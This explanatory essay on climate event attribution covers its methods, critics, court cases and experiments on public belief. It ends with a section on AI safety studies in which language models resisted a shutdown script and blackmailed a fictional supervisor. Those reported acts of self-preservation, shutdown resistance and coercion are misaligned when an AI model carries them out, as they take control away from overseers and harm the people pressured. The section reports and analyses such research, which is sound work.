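The committee also reviewed impact attribution, which estimates how much of the harm is due to climate change. The estimates of heat deaths for 2025 and 2026 belong to this field. It is newer than the attribution of weather events, and it is harder because the harm also depends on where people live, how they build and how well they can cope. Harm also does not rise in proportion to changes in the weather. Smiley and colleagues note that climate change increased the number of homes flooded by Harvey by a larger percentage than it increased the rain.

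Sparse records limit attribution research in much of the Global South, where climate models also tend to be less reliable. Record-breaking events are difficult to attribute for a different reason. A curve fitted to earlier years can give such an event a probability of zero, as happened with the Northwest heatwave.

Compound events, in which several extremes coincide, need more than the usual calculation for one variable. Suppose a hot summer and a dry summer each come once in ten years. If heat and drought were unrelated, a summer with both would come once in 100 years. If half of all hot summers were also dry, it would come once in 20. Researchers therefore have to estimate how warming changes the connection between heat and drought, as well as how it changes each one.

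The climate scientist Michael Mann thinks the committee was too cautious (*Comments on National Academy of Sciences Report on Climate Change*, 2026). He cites his own group's research on the jet stream, the band of fast wind that steers weather across the northern hemisphere. A weak jet stream can develop large waves that stall, keeping a region under the same hot or wet weather for days. The group found that one such pattern had tripled in frequency over 50 years and linked the rise to human-caused warming. The committee wrote that nobody had yet "definitively linked" the two.

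Mann argues that because climate models simulate this pattern poorly, attribution studies almost certainly underestimate the effect of climate change on long summer extremes. Models do underestimate the observed trend in extreme heat, which fits his argument. But McKinnon and Simpson found no sign that the Northwest's hottest days were warming faster than its average ones, which is some evidence against his argument for one of his examples. Mann also suggests that years of attacks may have made the committee timid without its members noticing, which would be very hard to test.

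### Does event attribution bypass the IPCC?

The field's most persistent critic is Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. In *Behind the Curtain*, he starts with the IPCC's method, which first asks whether a kind of extreme weather has changed by more than natural variability would explain, and only then asks why. For most kinds other than heat and cold, the IPCC has not detected a clear long-term trend in most regions. Yet World Weather Attribution seems to find large changes in almost everything. Kate Marvel, a NASA climate scientist, told the Academies committee that she had struggled to reconcile the two when talking to the public. Pielke thinks they differ because event attribution is "pseudoscience" promoted through press releases.

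Both sets of findings can be right, because a change can be too small to detect at one place and still make rare events much more likely. Suppose that in some town the heaviest daily rain of the year has a standard deviation of 30% of its average, and that warming raises it by 8% over 70 years. The usual test for a trend would detect the increase only about one time in ten. But if the rain follows an extreme value distribution with a shape parameter of zero, the same increase makes a once-in-100-years downpour about 1.8 times as likely.

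Pielke could fairly answer that nobody would learn of this 8% from the town's own rain gauge. The figure would have to come from physics, models or many gauges combined, so a researcher who relied on a trend in the local record would have weak evidence. But "bypass" is too strong a word, because the IPCC does attribute the increase in heavy rain to human influence, both globally and on some continents. It also draws on event attribution itself. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that is otherwise critical of the field, the IPCC has high confidence in studies showing that climate change increased the rain from tropical cyclones.

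Pielke's second charge is that researchers built the field for courts and headlines. He quotes World Weather Attribution researchers saying that event attribution was "originally suggested with the courts in mind", which is a fair description of Allen's 2003 article. Hurrell disagreed in POLITICO's *New climate report adds fuel to billion-dollar legal fight* (2026), saying that the research began as an effort to understand human-caused climate change and that he had never thought of it as something scientists came up with just for lawsuits. Researchers can have both motives. A wish to persuade is a good reason to check how they chose their data, and Pielke's criticism is most specific about that choice.

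### The choice of data

World Weather Attribution used four series of rainfall data to study floods in Nepal in 2024. Two came from the same data set. The one starting in 1950 showed no trend, while the one starting in 1979 showed a significant increase. Of the other two series, one showed an increase and one a decrease, so Pielke argues that the shortened version starting in 1979 decided the result. For a Mediterranean flood a year earlier, the group had set aside a different data set because it only went back to 1979, and relied mainly on a longer one that showed an increase.

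In a study of Argentina, four data sets implied that extreme rain had become less likely, but the group based its attribution on five weather stations, only one of which showed a significant trend. After a study of floods in central Europe, the group corrected a reported 50% increase in one data set to 5% and said the conclusions still held. Pielke says he assumes the researchers acted in good faith, but he argues that anyone with this many choices can find an effect without meaning to.

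The group disclosed all of these choices, which is how Pielke found them. In the Nepal study it warned that using the same data twice "distorts the relative weighting", but the warning did not remove the distortion. In its published method, the group calls for at least 50 years of data, and a series that began in 1979 had only about 46 in 2024. By Pielke's count, 11 of the 16 data sets in four recent studies began in 1979 or later. Pielke's criticism of the short records is good, and the group could answer it by setting a rule on them in advance and following it.

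Pielke's broader claim, that the method assumes its conclusion, is only partly right. The fitted curve can show no change or a decrease, as it did for the four Argentine data sets. However, the method attributes any change that follows global temperature to warming, which Sherman and colleagues also objected to. The published protocol warns about this, using the example of heat in India, where air pollution and irrigation matter as much as global warming. Pielke replies that such warnings rarely appear in the press releases.

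He also says that the group keeps the climate models that support the observed trend and discards the rest. But the group's protocol does not test whether models match that trend. It would also be surprising, if the group were choosing models that way, that the models the group kept for the Northwest heatwave and the Pakistan floods mostly showed much smaller changes than the observations did.

The group also publishes results that do not help the case against emissions. It found that climate change played at most a small role in Madagascar's food crisis, and it gave no overall figure for Pakistan. Pielke quotes a reviewer who helped get one of the group's early papers rejected in 2016 and who thought it added little beyond the rule that warmer air holds more moisture. The reviewer's doubt about whether the calculation was needed is reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with the charge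 of alchemy, because it implies that the answer agreed with well-known physics.

The protocol and the method for combining results have appeared in journals, but most individual rapid studies have not. The Academies committee recommended that groups that routinely produce rapid studies submit to periodic peer review. Such review would address one of Pielke's complaints without slowing down each study.

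### From inquiry to persuasion

The Cato article criticises the field less harshly than Pielke does. It accepts that both probability ratios and storylines can be useful, but argues that the field has drifted from inquiry towards persuasion. World Weather Attribution says it publishes quickly so that results arrive while an event is fresh in people's minds and they are deciding how to rebuild. The article finds the second reason unconvincing, arguing that few rebuilding decisions depend on an answer within days.

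Speed carries risks. Researchers estimated the effect of climate change on Hurricane Florence before it struck in 2018, and later cut their figures by a factor of about ten. But the author also writes that, to his knowledge, peer review has never substantially changed a World Weather Attribution study.

The article's best example is the group's study of the January 2025 wildfires in Los Angeles. The researchers stated "high confidence" that climate change had made the fires more likely because most of their evidence agreed. However, none of the links they found between warming and fire weather, rainfall or the length of the dry season was statistically significant.

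Combining inconclusive estimates can be legitimate. If three independent estimates each lie 1.3 standard errors above zero, none passes the usual significance test, but their average lies 2.25 standard errors above zero and passes. The Los Angeles estimates, however, were not independent and measured different things, so "high confidence" was an expert judgement. News reports that gave the best estimates without their ranges made it look like a measurement.

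The philosophical side of the dispute is about which mistakes to risk. In 2011 Trenberth proposed assuming human influence unless a study disproved it. If warming had no effect on a downpour, researchers who dropped that assumption only when the whole 95% range showed a decrease would wrongly blame climate change 97.5% of the time. Storyline studies, which take the weather pattern as given, can also overstate human influence if warming has made that pattern less common.

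Lennart Olsson and colleagues raised the opposite concern in 2022. They argued that the usual method creates "data injustices" because it is less likely to find an effect in poor regions with few weather stations. The Cato author agrees with Lloyd and Oreskes that the choice between the two errors is a matter of values, but he objects to choosing based on how the public will react. He also acknowledges that Trenberth's proposal cannot explain the results of attribution studies, because they have not adopted it.

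### Which events get studied

The figure that climate change worsened about three-quarters of extremes comes from Carbon Brief's map of published studies, which covers only the events researchers chose to study. The same share could be expected among all extremes only if the researchers had chosen events at random.

The Cato article cites the climate scientist Patrick Brown's argument that attribution studies leave out the events that climate change prevented. Suppose a region used to have 100 heatwaves and 100 cold spells a century. Warming doubles the heatwaves to 200 and halves the cold spells to 50. If researchers study every event that happens, they will find that warming made 80% of them (200 of 250) more likely. Their calculations are correct, but they leave out the 50 cold spells that warming prevented.

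Researchers also select which events to study. World Weather Attribution chooses events mainly by the harm they cause, news coverage favours dramatic findings, and several teams may study the same famous heatwave. Poor records can bias the map the other way. They make a study more likely to be inconclusive or not to happen at all, so the map may miss real effects in Africa and South America. Nobody knows the net effect of these biases.

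Selection affects the three-quarters figure far more than it affects the probability ratio for one well-defined event. A better way to estimate the overall share would be to set a threshold in advance and analyse every event that crosses it. Climate Central, a US research group, does something close to this for temperature, but nobody can yet do the same for thunderstorms. Claims Journal's *Scientists Affirm Climate Change Fuels Extreme Weather* (2026) describes how the group maps automatic estimates of how much climate change has altered the frequency of each day's temperature, including cold that has become rarer.

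### Attribution in court

In 2023, Multnomah County in Oregon, which includes Portland, sued more than a dozen fossil fuel companies over the Northwest heatwave. It wants more than $51 billion to cover damage and prepare for future disasters. In its complaint, the county cites the World Weather Attribution study and its phrase "virtually impossible", and claims that the heat dome "would have not occurred" without carbon pollution (Hiar, Clark and Harvey, 2026, *Inside the campaign to discredit a key climate science report*).

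The study showed that heat so extreme would have been far rarer without climate change. It did not show that the heat dome, a stalled area of high pressure, needed climate change to form. Without warming, the same weather would probably have been about 2°C cooler. The county's case is strong for the heat itself. A probability ratio of 150 gives a FAR of 0.993. Even the lower limit from observations alone, a ratio of 3.2, gives a FAR of 0.69, which is above the civil threshold of one half.

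Multnomah County (2026) announced that on 2 November 2026, Judge Adele Ridenour rejected requests to dismiss the case from all but one of the companies that had made them. The companies had argued that federal law on air pollution blocks the claims. Ridenour held that the claims are about the companies' alleged deception of the public, and that emissions are only part of how that deception allegedly caused harm. The county still has to connect the companies to the heat and the heat to its losses.

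This reasoning allowed the case to continue, but it lengthens the causal chain. The county has to show that deception led people to burn more fuel, that the extra fuel added to warming, and that the added warming worsened its losses. If the deception caused 5% of the warming so far (an invented figure), it added only about 0.1°C to the heatwave. In the hypothetical region used earlier for the Northwest, 0.1°C makes such heat about 10% more likely, far short of doubling its likelihood. Courts sometimes ask instead whether a defendant was a substantial factor in the harm, which would be easier to show. No trial has tested the county's scientific evidence yet.

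The first wrongful death suit against the oil industry raises the problem of attributing one person's death to climate change. Juliana Leon died during the heatwave in Washington state, and Law360's *Exxon, Chevron Can't Exit Climate Suit Over Wash. Heat Death* reports that a judge let her family's case proceed in July 2026. The family can say that such heat was almost impossible without climate change, but they also have to address the possibility that she would have died even if the day had been 2°C cooler.

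The US Supreme Court could end most of these cases without considering the science. On 5 October 2026 it heard an appeal by energy companies that Boulder, Colorado, is suing. The companies argue that federal law bars local governments from bringing such claims in state courts. The justices seemed divided, according to ABC News' *Justices divided over climate change case and liability for oil producers* (2026), and a decision is likely in 2027.

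If the cases survive, judges will decide which scientific evidence a jury may hear, based partly on how widely scientists accept it. The Academies' assessment could help the plaintiffs get their evidence admitted. Douglas Kysar of Yale Law School told POLITICO that it "might matter in litigation", mainly because it "helps underscore the rigor and legitimacy of existing findings". The assessment is mostly about technical methods and does not recommend how anyone should use the science.

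### Pressure on the Academies

Both sides watched who wrote the assessment because it might matter in court. On the day the committee first met, Pielke accused the Academies of "stealth advocacy" because one member worked with World Weather Attribution and another worked for an environmental group whose leaders supported climate lawsuits. He also objected that the Bezos Earth Fund paid for both World Weather Attribution and the assessment. Two federal agencies also helped fund the assessment.

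Argus Insight, an opposition research firm, sent at least nine records requests to universities where members worked. Hiar and colleagues link the scrutiny to two departures. A law professor resigned because she feared that such requests would expose her legal work, and the Academies removed the member from the environmental group on the day an oil industry website attacked her. On the day the assessment appeared, Republican leaders of the House science committee hinted at a subpoena in a letter.

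The Academies were already under criticism for a separate document, a chapter on climate science in a reference manual for judges. The Federal Judicial Center, which published the manual with them, dropped the chapter in February 2026 after Republican state attorneys general complained that it was biased. The Academies kept it online, and 24 attorneys general then asked federal departments to cut the Academies' funding. In August, after President Trump had also threatened their funding, the Academies took the chapter down pending an independent review, Scientific American reported in *National Academy of Sciences pulls climate chapter from judges’ manual* (2026). They said the review was about how the chapter came to be written, not the validity of climate science.

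Pielke (2026), in *"Behind the Scenes" at the National Academies*, quotes emails that a House committee published in September. The Academies had invited Michael Burger, a lawyer at a firm that represents many of the local governments suing oil companies, to write the chapter. The Judicial Center ruled him out because of that work, but he kept helping "behind the scenes", in his own words. Pielke also found that over 40% of the text on event attribution came from an article Burger led.

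The two named authors answer that scientists and judges reviewed the chapter extensively. That is relevant to whether it was accurate, but judges should still have been told that a lawyer for one side helped write it. A different group wrote the July assessment, so the emails do not bear on its ranking of events, which puts heat at the top and thunderstorms at the bottom, much as the Academies did in 2016.

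## Experiments on whether attribution statements change public belief

World Weather Attribution wants its results to reach people while an event is still fresh in their minds. Several teams have tested whether hearing such a result changes what people think. They show an attribution statement to a randomly chosen group, show something else to the rest, and compare the groups' answers.

An attribution statement could persuade people that climate change worsened a particular event, that it worsens such weather in general, or that governments should do more about it. In the experiments, the statements changed these three beliefs by very different amounts.

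### Telling Americans about the July 2023 heatwave

In *Communicating the links between climate change and heat waves* (2024), Thomas-Walters, Goldberg and colleagues surveyed 3,902 American adults about two months after a heatwave that covered much of the country. The figure they used came from the Climate Shift Index, Climate Central's automatic daily estimate, which rated the July heat "at least 5 times more likely" because of climate change.

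Participants answered the same questions before and after reading one of eight short texts:

- One control group read about how fast cheetahs run.
- A second control group read a paragraph about the heatwave that did not mention climate change.
- Six groups read that paragraph plus an attribution statement. Some saw "5 times more likely", some "400% more likely", and some that such heat used to come perhaps once in five years and now comes at least once a year. The other three groups saw "5 times" with an explanation of how warming makes heat likelier, how scientists calculate the figure, or both.

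Before reading anything, 53% of participants thought that climate change had made the heatwave "a lot" or "extremely" more likely. All six statements raised that share. The percentage version raised it most, to 6 points above the cheetah text, and the plain "5 times" version was a point behind.

The researchers also report each effect as d, the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation of the answers. For the percentage version, d was 0.17. If answers followed a bell curve, a random reader of that version would have about a 55% chance of giving a higher answer than a random reader of the cheetah text, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

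Belief about heatwaves in general changed at least as much. The share of participants who thought climate change was making US heatwaves "a lot" or "extremely" more likely started at 58%, and the version with both explanations raised it by 9 points (d = 0.19). The explanations added almost nothing, since the plain version raised the share by nearly as much.

The statements barely changed support for action. The researchers asked whether the federal government should do more to protect people from heatwaves caused by climate change, and the plain "5 times" statement had no detectable effect on the answers. The "once in five years" version had the largest effect (d = 0.07), but this was less than half of the 0.15 that the team had set as the smallest effect worth detecting when planning the experiment. It also came from an exploratory analysis of several messages and outcomes, where a few small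 differences will appear by chance.

The second control group also became more convinced of the link, although its text never mentioned climate change. The text may have reminded people of news reports that did. The group also saw the same Climate Central map of unusual heat as the attribution groups, with the legend removed, and the map may have had some effect.

### The same test in three countries

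Thomas-Walters, Goldberg and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating the Impact of Climate Change on Extreme Weather*, repeated the experiment with 10,813 people in India, the United Kingdom and the United States, and registered their hypotheses in advance. One control group again read about cheetahs, and another read a paragraph on the dangers of heatwaves and floods. Four other groups read that paragraph plus a sentence saying that, according to scientists, climate change had made heatwaves (or floods) at least "3 times" (or "200%") more likely in 2023.

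The sentence covers a whole year's weather rather than one event, so this is not quite event attribution. The main question was therefore about extreme weather in 2023 in general. At the start, 65% of participants thought climate change had made it "a lot" or "extremely" more likely, and the four messages raised this by 4.5 to 6.1 points.

The table gives the largest effects in both experiments, compared with the cheetah text:

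| Outcome | US, July 2023 heatwave | India, UK and US, weather of 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change made this event more likely | Up 6 points (d = 0.17) | Not asked |
| Climate change makes such weather more likely | Up 9 points (d = 0.19) | Up 6.1 points (d = 0.14) |
| Support for government action | d = 0.07 | d = 0.03 |

The paragraph without the final sentence had an effect on belief of d = 0.06, so roughly two-fifths of the largest effect came simply from reading about extreme weather. Three of the four messages also raised worry about climate change, by at most 0.06. Only the heatwave messages raised support for government action, mostly among British participants, and the effect was not significant in India or the United States. Only 3.2% of participants clicked through to World Weather Attribution's website when given the option at the end, and no message made them more likely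 to do so.

The messages had more effect on people who started out doubtful. The "3 times" heatwave message had a d of 0.20 among people with low initial belief and 0.06 among those with high initial belief. Someone who already gives the top answer can't go any higher. This probably also explains why only one of the four messages had a detectable effect in India, where 82% already saw a strong link.

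The wording of the number mattered little. The University of Oxford's *Turning extreme weather events into teachable moments for climate action* (2021) describes focus groups in which participants found an exact figure more convincing than a plain "more likely". Inkstick's *The Blame Game: Part II* adds that they understood "times" better than percentages, but each group had at most four people, all already worried about climate change. In the first American experiment, percentages did slightly better than "times", and in the larger one there was no difference.

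Surprisingly, the flood messages also raised belief about heatwaves, and vice versa. Participants found both claims about equally convincing, although the evidence is much weaker for floods than for heat. They seem to have taken away a general impression that climate change makes weather worse, rather than learning what the evidence supports.

Participants in both experiments gave their opinions moments after reading the message. Some may simply have repeated what they had just read when asked whether climate change was to blame, which would inflate the measured effect. The researchers suspect a bias in the other direction, because people who have already answered a question may stick to their first answer. The team did not contact participants again, so nobody knows how long the six-point change lasted.

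### When a politician makes the statement

In both experiments the message began with "Scientists say". Hai and Perlman (2022), in *Extreme weather events and the politics of climate change attribution*, instead showed a representative sample of American adults a politician who either did or did not connect wildfires to climate change. When the politician made the connection, Republicans rated the politician as less capable of dealing with weather-related disasters and were less supportive of efforts to protect against similar disasters in future.

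A message backfires when it pushes people away from what it was meant to encourage. Thomas-Walters and colleagues looked for a backfire and found none, even among Americans who dismiss climate change as unreal or harmless. They contrast this result with a 2019 paper by Dixon, Bullock and Adams that reported a backfire among sceptics.

The two sets of results are compatible because the experiments measured different outcomes. Hai and Perlman measured confidence in an official and support for protection, and a Republican could become more convinced that climate change worsens fires while losing confidence in the politician who mentioned it. The speaker and the hazard may both matter, but none of these experiments varied only the speaker.

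The loss of support is worrying because protection against fire is useful whatever caused the fire. The Oxford focus group researchers also worried that talking about climate change could distract people from how badly prepared a place was. Hai and Perlman suggest that fear that mentioning climate change will backfire helps explain why many members of Congress still avoid the subject. They found only a slight rise in politicians' willingness to link disasters to climate change in press releases.

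### Does knowing the cause change what people do?

People can say that the government should act without giving anything up. *Attribution to anthropogenic causes helps prevent adverse events* (Diekert, Goeschl and König-Kersting, 2025) tested behaviour with real money, although in a game that never mentioned the climate.

In the experiment, 3,031 people played an online game in pairs. Each player chose a cautious or a greedy option without knowing the partner's choice. The cautious option paid $1. The greedy option paid $3 if the partner was cautious, but if both players were greedy, both got nothing. The computer also drew a ball, which had a 40% chance of being red. A red ball wiped out both payments whatever the players had chosen. A greedy player who got nothing could therefore have lost the payment because the partner was also greedy, because the ball was red, or both. Everyone then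 played a second round with a new partner and a new ball.

Some players learned why they had lost and others did not. Among the 614 greedy players who got nothing in the first round, these shares switched to the cautious option in the second:

| What the player learned | Switched |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the cause | 32% |
| Only bad luck was to blame | 24% |
| Only the two players' greed was to blame | 45% |
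| Both would have caused the loss | 34% |

The gap between 45% and 24% is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.004). The gap between 45% and 32% is less certain (p = 0.03), and the one between 24% and 32% could easily be noise.

Knowing the cause did not help players in the second round, because the odds were the same as before. Players had also been told that about 60% of people choose the cautious option. At those odds, the greedy option paid $1.08 on average and the cautious one $0.60, so players who switched to the cautious option earned less on average but were less likely to get nothing. Diekert and colleagues suggest that these players may have switched out of guilt or regret.

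This is the best evidence that attribution can change behaviour, but the conditions were very different from those of a heatwave. The players knew the cause for certain, and each was one of two people responsible rather than one of billions. Some had also paid to learn the cause, so the informed players were partly self-selected.

Diekert and colleagues point out that players who learned of both causes behaved much like those who learned nothing. The game doesn't show whether people would respond as weakly to learning that a heatwave had both human and natural causes, as every heatwave does. An extreme heatwave usually needs both the warming and the weather pattern, and the game had no case in which both causes were needed. When both were present, the red ball alone would have wiped out the payment, so the greed was not necessary for the loss and its probability of necessity was zero.

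### Which events people already link to climate change

Most people already have a view before any researcher shows them a message. *Comparing public and scientific extreme event attribution to climate change* (Zanocco, Mote and colleagues, 2024) reports a September 2021 survey that asked 1,071 Americans how confident they were that the increased frequency and severity of five types of event could be linked to human-caused climate change. For wildfires, 47% were "very" or "extremely" confident, compared with 42% for extreme heat, 37% for heavy rain and floods, 36% for hurricanes and 33% for tornadoes.

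Apart from wildfires, this order resembles the National Academies' 2016 ranking. The survey took place during a severe fire season, when frightening pictures were common in the news. The Academies have since raised their rating for wildfires, so the public's view of them was less mistaken than it first appeared.

Individuals did much worse than the averages suggest. Zanocco and colleagues counted an answer as matching the science if it was one of the two correct options out of five, for example "very" or "extremely" confident for heat. Respondents' answers matched 38% of the time, slightly less than the 40% expected from random guessing. About 17% of respondents were "not at all confident" about any of the five events, which matches the science of 2016 on wildfires and tornadoes but not on the other three.

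Party made a large difference. For every type of event, Republicans were less confident than Democrats of a link to climate change, so they agreed less often with the science on heat. Overall, though, Democrats agreed with the science less often than Republicans did, because they also tended to link climate change to events such as tornadoes, where the evidence is weak. The Pew Research Center still found that among Americans who had recently experienced extreme weather, majorities in both parties saw at least some link to climate change.

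### What living through a disaster does

Reading a sentence can move belief by six points, but the evidence is mixed on whether experiencing extreme weather, such as a flood at home, changes it. *Extreme weather event attribution predicts climate policy support across the world* (Cologna, Meiler and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies in which experience raised belief, concern or support for climate policy, and others in which it made no difference. Studies that measure exposure objectively, instead of asking people what they went through, often find no effect.

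The effect on opinion seems to depend on the type of disaster. *The effect of different extreme weather events on attitudes toward climate change* used US data from 2010 to 2014 and found no significant change in attitudes after floods, hurricanes or severe storms. Fires increased support for climate efforts, but the effect had disappeared a year later. Few other results show how long a change of opinion lasts. A study described by Yale Climate Communications found that only hot, dry days made Americans more likely to think they had personally experienced global warming.

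Hazlett and Mildenberger (2020), in *Wildfire Exposure Increases Pro-Environment Voting within Democratic but Not Republican Areas*, studied votes, which are stronger evidence than survey answers. Californians living within 5 km of a recent wildfire were 5 to 6 percentage points more likely to vote for costly climate measures. The effect was close to zero beyond 15 km, and in Republican areas it was close to zero even near the fire.

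Hui, Zhao and colleagues found that living near a wildfire increased Republicans' support for policies to adapt to wildfire. A politician who blames the fire on climate change may lose some of that support.

### Does attribution produce support, or support produce attribution?

Cologna and colleagues also ran the largest survey on the subject, with 71,922 people in 68 countries. They asked respondents how much climate change had increased the impact of floods, heatwaves and four other kinds of extreme weather in their country over recent decades. The average answer was 3.8 on a scale from 1 to 5. People who gave higher answers were more supportive of five climate policies, from protecting forests (82% strongly in favour) to taxing high-emission foods such as beef (22%).

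Exposure was a much weaker predictor of support. For five of seven hazards, people in more exposed countries were no more supportive. Support was higher in countries with more exposure to wildfire and lower in those with more exposure to heavy rain, but both links disappeared after controlling for each country's size and general belief in climate change. This test is crude because it measures exposure across whole countries over decades, and nearly everyone had been through a heatwave.

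Supporting climate policy could make people more likely to blame climate change for extreme weather, rather than the other way around, as Cologna and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose that in a town of 100 people, 50 support climate policy and 50 oppose it, and nobody will ever change sides. After a flood, 40 of the supporters and 15 of the opponents blame climate change. A survey would then find that 73% of those who blame climate change support the policy (40 of 55), compared with 22% of the rest (10 of 45). But convincing everyone in town that climate change caused the flood would not increase support for the policy.

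There is good evidence that people interpret weather in ways that confirm their existing views, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. According to Yale Climate Communications, 60% of Democrats but only 22% of Republicans say they have personally experienced global warming, and members of the two parties can disagree even when they live in the same house. Naked Capitalism's *Experiencing Natural Disasters Increases Partisan Disagreement on Climate Change* (2024) describes a similar split over climate change's role in Hurricane Ian, which struck Florida in 2022.

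Views also affect what people remember. Hui and colleagues found that Republicans were less likely than Democrats to recall smoke and wildfires, partly because of their beliefs about climate change, though this distortion was smaller among people who had been close to a fire. This makes it hard to interpret another of Zanocco and colleagues' findings, that Republicans who said extreme weather had harmed them were more confident about the link to climate change for every type of event except heat. The harm may have persuaded them, or those who already accepted the link may have been more likely to report harm. Zanocco and colleagues looked for signs of such a bias and found none, but their data were too coarse to rule it out.

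Experiments avoid this problem because they randomly assign who reads the statement. The statements moved belief only slightly, so their tiny effects on support don't show that attribution is unimportant. If raising belief by one standard deviation raises support by 0.2, a message that raises belief by 0.14 would raise support by about 0.03, which is what the heatwave messages did in the three-country experiment. Attribution could therefore have a modest effect on support, but one much smaller than the gap between the two groups in the invented town.

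### The missing evidence on real news coverage

None of these studies shows that news coverage of a real attribution result changes opinion for more than a few minutes. The experiments gave people one clear, undisputed statement. In real life, people choose their news sources, may see only the headline, and may hear someone like Pielke call the whole field pseudoscience. They also hear such results repeatedly, which could strengthen or weaken the effect. The experiments also did not test inconclusive results like the one for Pakistan, so we don't know whether hearing that "scientists could not put a figure on it" leaves people better informed or just more doubtful.

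The closest evidence on the effect of real coverage is indirect. In the three-country experiment, the "200%" heatwave message had about twice the effect on people who seldom heard about extreme weather in the media (d = 0.19) as on those who often did (d = 0.09). People who often heard such news may already have been persuaded by it, or they may have paid more attention to it because they were already worried, so the direction of causation is again unclear.

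Researchers could start to separate these explanations by surveying the same people before a rapid study and again months later, in places where the local media covered the study and places where they did not. Over the longer term, the opinions of Democrats and Republicans in the United States have moved in opposite directions. According to Gallup figures in *Climate Change Beliefs*, the share of Democrats who thought the effects of global warming had already begun rose from 61% in 2001 to 82% in 2021, while the share of Republicans fell from 48% to 29%.

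## AI models that resisted shutdown or blackmailed: alarming behaviour with ordinary explanations

Many people link a wildfire to climate change before any researcher has studied it. People also tend to explain alarming behaviour by an AI model before anyone has investigated it. In 2025, researchers reported that language models had disabled a shutdown mechanism and blackmailed a fictional supervisor who planned to switch them off. Self-preservation seemed the obvious motive in both cases.

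The shutdown resistance and the blackmail both happened in staged tests, so other researchers could rerun them hundreds of times, changing one detail at a time. Climate scientists can rerun extreme weather this way only in simulations. The reruns pointed to more ordinary causes, such as conflicting instructions, but did not rule out self-preservation.

### Maths problems and a shutdown script

Palisade Research designed the shutdown test. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes the fullest version, in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a list of maths problems. Each model had to run a short command to get the next problem. Partway through, the model saw a message saying that its next request would trigger a script to shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88%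 to 95% of runs.

An instruction to allow the shutdown cut the rate of shutdown resistance to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% only when the researchers told it that allowing the shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda looked for the cause in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*. They built a similar test and ran it on the model Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each of five conditions. They counted how often the model went straight on to the step that would shut it down:

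| Condition | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| The same, plus that this overrides the maths and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |
| No advance instruction, but the shutdown comes after the maths is finished | 100% |

The 7% looks worse than it is, because any other next step, including saving results or handing in answers early, counted as a failure. But even after the advance instruction, some runs included attempts to disable the script.

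The researchers got the idea for the third condition from Gemini's chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it acts. Whenever Gemini failed to comply after the advance instruction, it had written that it needed to finish the maths or save its progress. The researchers predicted that the resistance would disappear if the instructions specified which task took priority, and it did. The same wording worked on o3 and o4-mini, in 500 runs each.

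The evidence has some gaps. The clearer wording also told the model how to comply, so clarifying which instruction took priority may not explain the whole rise from 84% to 100%. A thousand runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%. Gemini also may not have believed the threat. In 89% of the failures after the advance instruction, it had considered whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. If it thought nothing real was at stake, its calm about being wiped is weak evidence about whether it has a drive to survive.

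One reader objected that the original instruction was clear enough. They said that someone sitting a maths quiz who has agreed to hand over their pen when asked doesn't hide it. The researchers replied that an escape room is a better comparison. If a player hears a voice announce that taking the key will end the game, they may reasonably suspect that this is part of the game.

The conflict between instructions has a fraction of attributable risk (FAR), the measure used for heatwaves, of 1, because the resistance disappeared without it. The unfinished task also has a FAR of 1, because the resistance disappeared when the maths was already finished, so both were necessary. A mild preference for survival that matters only when instructions are unclear would produce the same results, and Google DeepMind does not rule out such a preference.

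Another critic thought the exercise missed the point, because a model does not need a survival instinct to resist shutdown. Staying switched on helps with almost any task, so a model needs only a task and the ability to see what stands in the way. Safety researchers had warned about this for years. One of the researchers replied that a goal a user has just given the model is very different from one it carries from one context to the next. A user can limit the first kind by stating priorities. The two largely agree about what happened in this test, but they disagree about whether such instructions will keep working as models get better at long tasks, which a test using maths problems cannot settle.

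### Blackmail

In the blackmail test, which Aengus Lynch and colleagues described in 2025, Anthropic's Claude 4 had access to a fictional company's emails. As Thorstad recounts, the emails revealed that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. The model threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

The prompt, the text the model received at the start, included an instruction to analyse its situation and what this implied for "your ability to continue pursuing your goals". *If we had a misalignment warning shot* reports that when Hopman and colleagues removed that instruction, the blackmail rate of Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 86% to 18%. That is a probability ratio of 4.8 and a fraction of attributable risk (FAR) of 0.79. If the instruction never discouraged blackmail, about four in five of the blackmail attempts would not have happened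 without it.

This makes the instruction a major cause, but self-preservation could still be one too. The instruction drew the model's attention to its own future, so it may have worked by bringing out that motive. The model also resorted to blackmail in 18% of runs without the instruction, which is a high rate.

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) tested the motive more directly by resampling. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so one prompt can lead to different chains of thought and different actions. To resample, researchers cut a transcript off at a chosen point, let the model continue from there many times, and count the outcomes. If blackmail becomes rarer when a sentence is missing, that sentence contributed to it.

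The researchers took four openly available models, collected 20 chains of thought from each that had ended in blackmail, and ran 100 continuations for every sentence. The models often restated a deleted idea a few lines later, so the researchers kept deleting it until it no longer reappeared. Sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" took one to four attempts to remove for good, fewer than any other type. Removing them hardly changed the mix of outcomes. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when nothing changes, was 0.001 to 0.003. With only two outcomes, each about equally likely, that would be a shift of two to four percentage points.

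Sentences that laid out a plan had a larger effect, which is unsurprising because a model that has written a plan to blackmail someone is already close to doing it. The self-preservation result is more informative, but it measures only the effect of written sentences, and a model can act on something it never writes down. When Macar and colleagues gave another model multiple-choice questions with a hint that favoured a wrong answer, the hint changed its answers even when the chain of thought did not mention it. Self-preservation could likewise have influenced the blackmail without being mentioned. None of the four models was a Claude model, so the two blackmail studies do not directly support each other.

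### Reading, predicting, editing and rerunning

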